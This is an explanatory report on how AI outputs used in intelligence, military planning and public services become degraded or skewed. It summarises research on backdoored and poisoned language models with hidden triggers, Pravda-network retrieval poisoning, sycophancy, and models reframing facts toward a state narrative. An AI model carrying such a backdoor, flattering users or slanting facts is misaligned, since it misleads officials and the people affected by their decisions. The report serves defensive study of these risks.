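# Degraded and skewed AI outputs in intelligence assessment, operational planning and civil resource allocation

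## Where AI outputs enter official decisions, and what is feared

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise intelligence, draft military plans, sort applications for public services and flag suspicious payments. In most of these uses, the AI is part of a decision-support system, which is software that gives information, rankings or recommendations to a person, such as an officer, caseworker or bank investigator, who then makes the decision. But much of what that person knows about the case may have come through the software, and a wrong output can look exactly like a right one. Here, "corrupted output" means an output that is less accurate than it should be, or whose errors lean consistently in one direction, whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

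### How models produce outputs

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs many examples through the function, measures how far each answer is from the correct one, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers stop adjusting the parameters, test the model on examples that were not used in training, and put it into use.

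A predictive scoring model turns the facts of a case into one number, usually an estimate of how likely something is: that a claim is fraudulent, say, or that a borrower will default. One simple form, logistic regression, adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are facts about the case, and the weights w and starting value b come from training on past cases. In an invented example, a bank's model starts every payment at −4, adds 2 if the recipient is new and adds 1.5 if the sum is unusually large. A large payment to a new recipient then has z = −0.5 and a probability of about 0.38. The bank sends every payment above 0.30 to an investigator, so a person would review this one. If training had set the last weight at 1.0 instead of 1.5, the same payment would have scored about 0.27 and gone through without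 review.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) report this kind of inconsistency in Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo. When they asked it on another day which military documents it could usefully summarise, Copilot gave a different list. They still concluded that summarising and drafting were the abilities armed forces could adopt most directly, and these matter most in the intelligence and planning examples below.

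*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes several stages in training a language model. Pre-training uses enormous, only partly curated collections of text from the internet. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour with a much smaller set of example instructions and answers. Finally, people judge the model's answers, and further training favours the kinds they preferred.

Retrieval, unlike training, supplies a model with documents at the moment it answers a question. Software searches a store of documents, such as the open web or an agency's own archive, and gives the model the passages that best match the question to use in its answer. What a model learned in training stays in its parameters until someone retrains or alters it, and is hard to trace to a particular sentence. A retrieved document affects only the answers for which the search finds it, and an analyst can read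 it, but its contents can change overnight. Hershkovitz notes that retrieval therefore increases exposure to false material, which can reach a model already in service as well as one still in training.

### From data to decision

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over both observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. The service collects reports from recruited sources, satellite photographs and intercepted messages. An AI tool can sort this material, flag what looks new and draft a summary or a judgement. An analyst edits the draft, and the finished report goes to a policymaker or a commander who cannot inspect its subject, such as a missile site, in person.

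The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, but not to do the analysts' thinking for them. The article also reports that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, describing the first report as the work of AI with no human involvement. It also reports that the coworkers will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

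In 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an accidental AI error. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo, and the resulting intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials traced the error and called off the operation. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays this account from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the false report "almost started a war". CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying.

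Military planners combine intelligence of this kind with their own records of units, fuel and ammunition. A decision-support system can summarise the situation and propose several courses of action, the military term for alternative ways of carrying out a mission. Staff officers compare these, sometimes by playing them out against a simulated enemy, and the commander picks one and issues orders. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced a prototype contract for such a system, called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine Scale AI's software agents with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models, and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe would get it first. By May the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use its work on the project in Pacific Sentry, an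 annual tabletop exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

In June 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) announced Agent Network, a newer system that sits closer to combat. It uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department states that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets, which keeps it within the definition of decision support. However, the commander now chooses from a list drawn up by software and has little time to ask what the list leaves out. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns persist about how much power such agents should have and who governs them.

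AI could also be used in more routine planning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined ammunition resupply for Army artillery and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties. It argued that decision-support tools could bring gains there comparable to those the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had already made in directing artillery fire with Maven, a US military targeting and battle-management system. In resupply, a tool might forecast how many shells a unit will fire. The forecast sets a delivery schedule, and the schedule determines which unit has shells left on a given day.

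In public services, the process usually starts with a form on which an applicant for a visa or benefit supplies facts. The agency adds its own records, a scoring model estimates risk or urgency, and software sorts the applications into queues. A caseworker decides the applications near the top with the score in view, while those the model rates as safe may get only a light check. Hershkovitz, writing in April 2026, lists immigration decisions, fraud detection, benefits distribution and emergency management among the government services that increasingly rely on shared AI components, but names no specific agency or system. Hershkovitz's concerns are that a screening model could misjudge a traveller's risk, an emergency system could put the wrong call first, or a benefits model could deny support or send it to the wrong place.

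Financial monitoring works in much the same way at far greater volume. A bank's software compares each payment with past patterns and scores it. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert, which an investigator at the bank reviews. If the investigator still finds the payment suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities, who may open a case. Hershkovitz's 2026 account names anti-money-laundering systems, fraud detection, credit scoring and financial risk models as uses that depend on machine learning from large stores of historical data, though it again describes the field in general and not a particular bank. Here, as in public services, the software determines which cases a person will look at. An investigator may correct a wrong alert but will not review a payment that the software should have flagged and did not.

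### The argument of the INSS memorandum

Hershkovitz wrote *Data Poisoning Primer* for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and MAFAT, the Ministry of Defense's research and development directorate, supported the project behind it. *Data Poisoning Primer* covers the deliberate placing of false or manipulated material where a model will learn from it or look it up. Much of its argument about national security concerns possible events rather than past ones. Hershkovitz grants that attacks on the training stages of language models "remain largely theoretical" in deployed models, while the INSS executive summary describes data poisoning in general as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability".

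To show how a small manipulation could reach a national decision, Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-storey building. The data layer at the bottom covers how information is collected and checked, and its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it. Above it, the algorithm layer holds the model and the training that turns data into parameters. The application layer at the top is where people and institutions use the outputs. In a visa office, the old case files belong to the data layer, the scoring model to the algorithm layer, and the officer's screen and resulting decision to the application layer. A fault can enter at any layer, and one that enters in the data layer may first become visible in the application layer, as an odd recommendation with no obvious cause. Hershkovitz concentrates on the data layer, arguing that security debates tend to treat data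 as a neutral resource or a detail for engineers.

The memorandum's chapters on national security, especially 4.1 to 4.5, rest on five premises, though Hershkovitz does not number them. They are that corruption can enter AI outputs unnoticed, that people act on those outputs, that shared components spread the corruption, that its effects accumulate and look like ordinary error, and that these effects surface when people rely on the outputs most. The later sections test each premise in turn.

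Corruption in a model could go unnoticed because engineers measure accuracy on clean test examples, and a well-designed manipulation does not reduce that accuracy. Routine data cleaning may even remove the small irregularities that would have revealed the tampering. Some fields also have little ground truth, meaning facts for checking outputs later. Hershkovitz gives the example of a satellite classifier, which could mislabel objects for months because no observer can contradict it.

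Hershkovitz argues that people will act on corrupted outputs because of how institutions treat AI. Decision-makers may take an output as authoritative when it is only probable, and people absorb distorted answers and then repeat them. (Psychologists call following a machine's wrong advice "automation bias".) The false material does not have to persuade users directly, since they may see only a summary or ranking that draws on it. An analyst's own knowledge is not a sure defence, because analysts and models draw on many of the same public sources, including Wikipedia, and both may reason from the same false entry. Hershkovitz also warns that leaders who merely suspect poisoning may slow their decisions or give up useful tools.

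One fear is that corruption could spread through the AI supply chain, because few agencies build a model from scratch. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, infrastructure operators reuse open-source image-analysis models, and government departments share language-processing components. Hershkovitz calls the result a "one-to-many" risk. One corrupted language component could misclassify visa applications in one department and fraud indicators in another, and an adversary could influence a classified system without breaking into a classified network.

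Hershkovitz expects the damage to be gradual in many cases. Supplies might go to the wrong depot a little more often, maintenance might fall behind schedule, a grid operator might prepare for slightly less electricity demand than arrives, or a port might develop bottlenecks. All of these also happen for innocent reasons, and engineers already expect drift, the normal decline in a model's accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data. Staff would therefore have little reason to look for another explanation. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning in finance "resembles a shift in economic conditions" rather than a hack.

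The premise about timing covers two kinds of failure. The first is dormant corruption, which appears only under a particular condition, called a trigger. Although the chapter's title includes the phrase "time-triggered activation", Hershkovitz explains that the trigger is normally a circumstance rather than a date, for example a signal environment that exists only in wartime. Peacetime tests would never produce that environment, so they would not reveal the fault. The second kind needs no trigger. Slow losses of readiness or accuracy matter most when a system has no slack, as when a heatwave strains a grid whose forecasts have been too low. In a crisis, Hershkovitz argues, officials would rely on AI for intelligence, command, logistics and public response more than at any other time, and they could still mistake the failure for ordinary drift.

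## The difference between degraded and skewed outputs

AI outputs can be wrong in two ways that affect decisions differently. Degraded outputs are less accurate than those the same system would produce if nothing had gone wrong with its data, training or use, and their errors lean in no particular direction. A degraded forecast may be too high one day and too low the next. Skewed outputs have errors that lean consistently one way, like forecasts that are nearly always too low. Both terms describe a pattern over many outputs, so a single mistake, like the chatbot's about the Chinese ship's cargo, is not enough to tell whether a system's outputs are degraded or skewed.

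### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate the two patterns by splitting up the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between estimates and the truth. Call the true value t, a model's estimate X, and the long-run average of its estimates m. Each error then has two parts:

X − t = (X − m) + (m − t)

The first part is the estimate's distance from the model's own average, and the second is that average's distance from the truth. Squaring both sides and averaging over many estimates gives:

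mean squared error = (m − t)² + average of (X − m)² = bias² + variance

The cross term, 2(X − m)(m − t), drops out because X − m averages zero. Degradation raises the variance and skew raises the bias, and a model's outputs can be both degraded and skewed.

Suppose an ammunition tool forecasts how many shells to send in each of 10,000 deliveries. Its errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 10 shells. Most of the errors cancel out, so the typical error in the average is only 10/√10,000 = 0.1 shells. A second tool is exactly 1 shell too low every time, so its average error is 1 shell however many deliveries it forecasts. Over all 10,000 deliveries, the first tool's total is typically off by about 1,000 shells, while the second tool's total is 10,000 too low.

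For any single delivery, though, the first tool is much worse, with a mean squared error of 100 compared with 1 for the second. A surplus at one battery does not help another that has run out. Degraded outputs therefore do most of their harm in individual cases, while even a small skew can distort totals, trends and the policies that officials base on them.

The cancelling also depends on the errors being independent. With n estimates, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ is just 0.01, perhaps because every forecast relies on the same weather data, the first tool's average is typically off by about 1 shell instead of 0.1, which is as large as the skew.

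In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in a language model. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, but bias did not change. Averaging a model's repeated answers to a question can therefore reduce scatter without removing bias.

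### A skew confined to one subject

Suppose 1% of an agency's questions concern one country, and a model that used to answer all of them correctly now gets half wrong. That adds 50 wrong answers per 10,000 questions and lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. A 500-question test would include about five questions on that country, so the model would get two or three more wrong, which could easily be chance.

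If the 50 wrong answers overstate the country's military strength as often as they understate it, the model is degraded on that subject, but if nearly all of them understate it, the model is skewed. Hershkovitz draws a related distinction between untargeted data poisoning attacks, which lower a model's general reliability, and targeted ones, which change particular outputs and leave accuracy normal elsewhere.

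Skews in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall score. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages for, against and neutral on each topic in each language, and the researchers measured where its neutral passages fell between its arguments for and against. The language of the request by itself explained about 1% of the variation, while combinations of language and topic explained another 6.4%. Two languages that diverged on one topic could converge or swap sides on another, so an audit that gave each language a single score would have missed most of the effect of language.

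### Hallucination, drift and other related terms

Several familiar terms, including hallucination, describe the content or cause of an error but not its direction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods and give examples of both degraded and skewed outputs. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1, so every answer was too high.

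Stale data is information that used to be correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) draws on a classification that separates outdated knowledge from missing facts and faulty reasoning. An old count of a growing navy's ships will be too low, which is a skew, but old data on something that goes up and down may be wrong in either direction. Drift is broader because it can affect learned patterns as well as facts. A fraud model may have current data on every bank and still misclassify payments because criminals have changed their methods.

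Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Its direction depends on the user, so it may average out among people who disagree but become a steady skew in an office where everyone shares an assumption. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested something close to this by asking models to summarise criminal cases for a named role. On a scale where positive scores favour the defendant, GPT-4o's choice of facts scored 0.012 for a defence lawyer and 0.001 for a prosecutor. DeepSeek's scored 0.041 and 0.019. These differences are small, and following an instruction about the audience is not quite sycophancy.

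Open propaganda differs from all of these because the reader can see the material and judge its source. A model's output is skewed if it regularly repeats a state broadcaster's false claims as facts, but not if it accurately summarises the broadcaster's report and names the broadcaster. A model can also pick up a skew without anyone planting false material. In the opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Mark Ginsberg argues that reporting restrictions in Iran, Israel and the Gulf states and US pressure on satellite companies to publish fewer images affect what models learn about the Middle East, though he does not measure the effect.

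### Harder cases

A summary can be skewed even if every sentence in it is true. If it leaves out one side's evidence, a careful reader will reach a conclusion that the full source does not support. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 management discussions from large US companies' quarterly reports. GPT-5.4 mini cut each one to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged each company's prospects as bad, neutral or good, once from the original and once from the summary. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the original.

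The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons that put them in context. This context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but 9% in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements reverted to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other omitted facts. The readers in this experiment were models, so it does not show how often a human analyst would have changed their mind.

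A changed judgement is not automatically a skewed one, because changes in both directions may balance. Lee and colleagues found that some summarising models tended to make companies look worse and others better, and a consistent tendency of that kind is a skew. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found something closer to balance in older models' summaries of news interviews. <!-- -->

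In that 2025 paper, between 7.3% and 8.6% of the summaries turned a neutral interview negative, and at least 8.9% turned a negative one neutral.

A forecast can pick the right outcome and still be skewed if its confidence is too high. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. It is usually right about what will happen, but its probabilities are 20 points too high. The Brier score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses to test models on prediction-market questions, is the mean squared error of such probabilities. This model would average:

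0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gave 50% every time would score 0.25. A model that gave 70% would score 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 lean, as expected from the decomposition.

Models can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems, but solved nine (10.3%). *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 systematically underconfident when judging scientific evidence, and *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent tendency towards either in football forecasts. An agency therefore cannot correct every forecast by the same amount. It also cannot simply choose the most accurate model, because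 the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its results.

Sometimes a developer may intend the slant. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, on politically sensitive subjects. One answer called a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue a "military parade". Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the Chinese government's narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing. Most answers from all nine models left out expected facts, but usually without replacing them with anything false. Among answers that followed the official narrative, 57.0%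 of the factual failures involved invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9% among the rest.

AI judges produced these figures, and human experts often disagreed about which answers followed the official narrative. The Qwen generations also differed in size and design, and the experiment could not establish what Alibaba intended. Under the definition used here, an output is skewed if its errors lean away from the facts, whatever the developer intended and even if the developer is satisfied with it. Deliberate caution in using an output does not make it skewed. The bank in the earlier example reviews any payment with a fraud probability above 0.30, although many of those payments will be legitimate. That is a policy for using the score, which can still be accurate.

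Some disputed questions have no neutral answer from which to measure a skew. Whether a missile site is active has a true answer even if nobody can check it, but whether abortion should be legal depends on people's values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that for questions of value, we seek the response with the highest equal approval from both sides. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 issues. Responses with a short paragraph for each side met this standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. The default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals, while Grok's did not.

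*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) instead adapts Wikipedia's rules, which include presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones. The two standards can conflict, since a response that gives a fringe view equal space might please both sides and still break Wikipedia's rule. Anyone who calls an answer to such a question skewed therefore needs to say which standard they are using. Comparing several models can't replace a standard, because the models may all lean the same way. When Amayuelas and colleagues had an AI judge compare how well models argued each side, all 11 models favoured the same side on gender, immigration and climate change.

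### The ordinary unreliability of current models

Even without an attack, the best current models make some mistakes and give inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

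The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but they were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question can help only with the second group. The consistent failures are not necessarily skewed, however, because the scores record only whether an answer was wrong, not in which direction.

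Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Because these errors are correlated, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt.

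The wording of a prompt adds further variation. In *Clash of Languages*, 88% of the variation in where neutral passages fell came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model. Two analysts who phrase a question differently may therefore get different answers from a system that is working normally, which makes a small, targeted skew hard to see. Even for GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score had a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points, three times the half-point fall in the example of a skew confined to one country.

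## How model outputs become corrupted

False material can reach a model through its training data or through retrieval, and a slant can also come from the developer's choices or from ordinary web text. Almost all the evidence on training data comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers poisoned models they had built or adapted. The evidence on retrieval is more direct, because researchers have repeatedly tested chatbots that the public uses.

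### Poisoned training data

Early experiments used much simpler models than today's chatbots. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues used linear regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case to predict a quantity. Their models predicted patients' weekly doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous if the dose is too large or too small. When false records made up 8% of the training data, the dose recommended by one type of model changed by 75% for half of the patients. When they made up 20%, it changed by 139%. The false records altered the model's weights, so the recommended doses changed even for patients whose own records were accurate.

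Jagielski and colleagues aimed to degrade the predictions in general, not to skew doses up or down. The result was also not subtle, because a doctor would probably question a change of more than 30 milligrams a week, which was the median dose before the attack. The researchers also tested a defence that repeatedly refits the model while leaving out the records that fit it worst, and this brought the error back to within 1% of its original level. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reported another warfarin experiment, with only 2% false records. The attack still did harm, and a similar defence greatly reduced the number of patients who would have received an unacceptable dose. Both experiments took place on computers and affected no one's treatment.

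Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data. This made the largest models look safest, because few attackers could supply even 2% of the text used to train one. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make each model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

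A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to each token:

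perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, and by the end of training the increase was more than 200.

Any reader would notice gibberish, so it is very different from a subtle skew. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that switched a model's answers from English to German, and one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. But they did not test whether a few hundred documents could instil a small factual bias, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found in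 its experiments that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed, so 250 documents is not a universal threshold.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a subtle skew. They trained models on web text containing traces of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 52.5% of the time after clean training and 63.7% to 71.5% of the time after poisoned training. The smallest amount of poison that produced this effect was roughly 520,000 tokens, not much more than in the 250 documents of the gibberish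 experiment.

Fine-tuning the models on clean instructions and answers removed most of the skew. In the largest model, the shift fell from 11–19 percentage points to 2–3. At the highest dose of poisoned data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that pattern continues in much bigger models, a slight preference planted in pre-training may rarely reach users.

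Graf and colleagues also estimated how often material that outsiders add to web pages would end up in training data. They simulated this on archived pages, without posting anything on live sites. The estimate was about 0.13% of pages in a large web archive, because few pages accept such material and filtering removes most of those that do. That is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one major training set. Commercial developers may use different filters, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

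False facts may behave differently from brand preferences. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested the effect of further pre-training finished models on false statements. The false claims carried over to kinds of task that were not in the poisoned text. In the first 300 training steps, the models gave fluent but false justifications, such as claiming that helium has four protons (it has two). After more poisoned training, their reasoning became repetitive, which a user would be more likely to notice. Scores on truthfulness and harmlessness benchmarks did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons.

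Fine-tuning can introduce a skew as well as remove one. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on harmless-looking text with a hidden bias. For a stereotype linking social class to laziness, the share of answers an AI judge rated as biased rose from 18.8% to 80.4%. Scores on three standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding typically changed by no more than 0.1 points. This supports Hershkovitz's premise that ordinary accuracy tests can miss corruption, although a test for social bias would easily have caught this bias.

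The models that researchers poisoned during pre-training were much smaller than the ones governments now buy, and none received the full later training of a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues poisoned one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only through fine-tuning, so that test could not show whether corruption from pre-training survives later training. The experiments show that poisoned training data can skew a model without affecting its general scores, but they do not establish that a skew planted on the public web would survive in a leading model.

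### Seeded web content and the Pravda network

Retrieval offers a quicker route, because a web page can affect answers as soon as a search finds it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a collection of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the network relies heavily on machine translation and has targeted more than 80 countries and regions. (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

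In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by a Moscow-based news network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that it was writing more for AI systems than for human readers.

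*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, soon challenged this account. Researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 prompts to four chatbots on a single day in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most answers citing Pravda noted that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but about a third presented them as one side of conflicting reports.

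The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories on topics reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call this lack of coverage a "data void" and argue that chatbots cite Pravda in these cases because searches find little else, not because Russia has successfully manipulated the models.

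The two explanations overlap. A gap in reliable coverage may explain why a chatbot finds a Pravda page, but someone still had to publish the page, and a hostile state can fill gaps on purpose. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because better journalism would fill a gap and blocking a network would not. It also affects who is at risk, because most people will never ask about a particular laboratory in Armenia or village in eastern Ukraine, but an intelligence analyst might do so every day.

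Newer studies have used larger samples and different kinds of questions. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Дослідження* (2026) that the British think tank Demos had tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, in July 2026. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In the largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

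| Study | Questions | Sample | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Broad and narrow Kremlin-linked claims | 416 answers from 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 answers from 5 models | About 17% |
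| GDI | Contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 answers from 2 models | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 answers from 5 models, including answers to ordinary news questions | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary questions |

These figures are not directly comparable, partly because the studies count different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims, still far above the rate in the broader studies. Obscure topics therefore seem to be a weakness, even though models give sound answers to most questions about Ukraine.

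GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain statement that the village had fallen. An official who asked once could have received either. In a separate test on Claude, GDI blocked 191 websites. This removed almost all of them from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample was too small to show whether blocking helps.

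*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study by researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations. Most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

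These citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain them. They did not become more common as the election approached, and the pattern in Russian was similar for Sweden's election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference to how the assistants choose sources in each language, not to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so the high rate of hostile citations does not indicate a high rate of false statements. But an agency that searches in Russian for information about Russia could get more one-sided sources than it would in English.

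Articles from the Pravda network may also be entering training data, although the evidence is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share, since Common Crawl adds roughly two billion pages a month. Souly and colleagues' experiment is a poor basis for estimating the pages' effect. The pages far outnumber its 250 documents, but ordinary propaganda articles are not written to teach a model one response to one trigger.

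DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word, which strongly suggests that the article was in its training data. The same test found no trace of articles from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, even though the archive holds almost 10,000 of its pages, so a model does not necessarily learn material that is in the archive. DFRLab could not run a useful test for Pravda because most of the network's pages are newer than the model. Breaking Defense did not distinguish between RT and Pravda when it published Ginsberg's claim that a major model had reproduced the Pravda, RT and Chinese material nearly verbatim.

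### Slant that comes with the model

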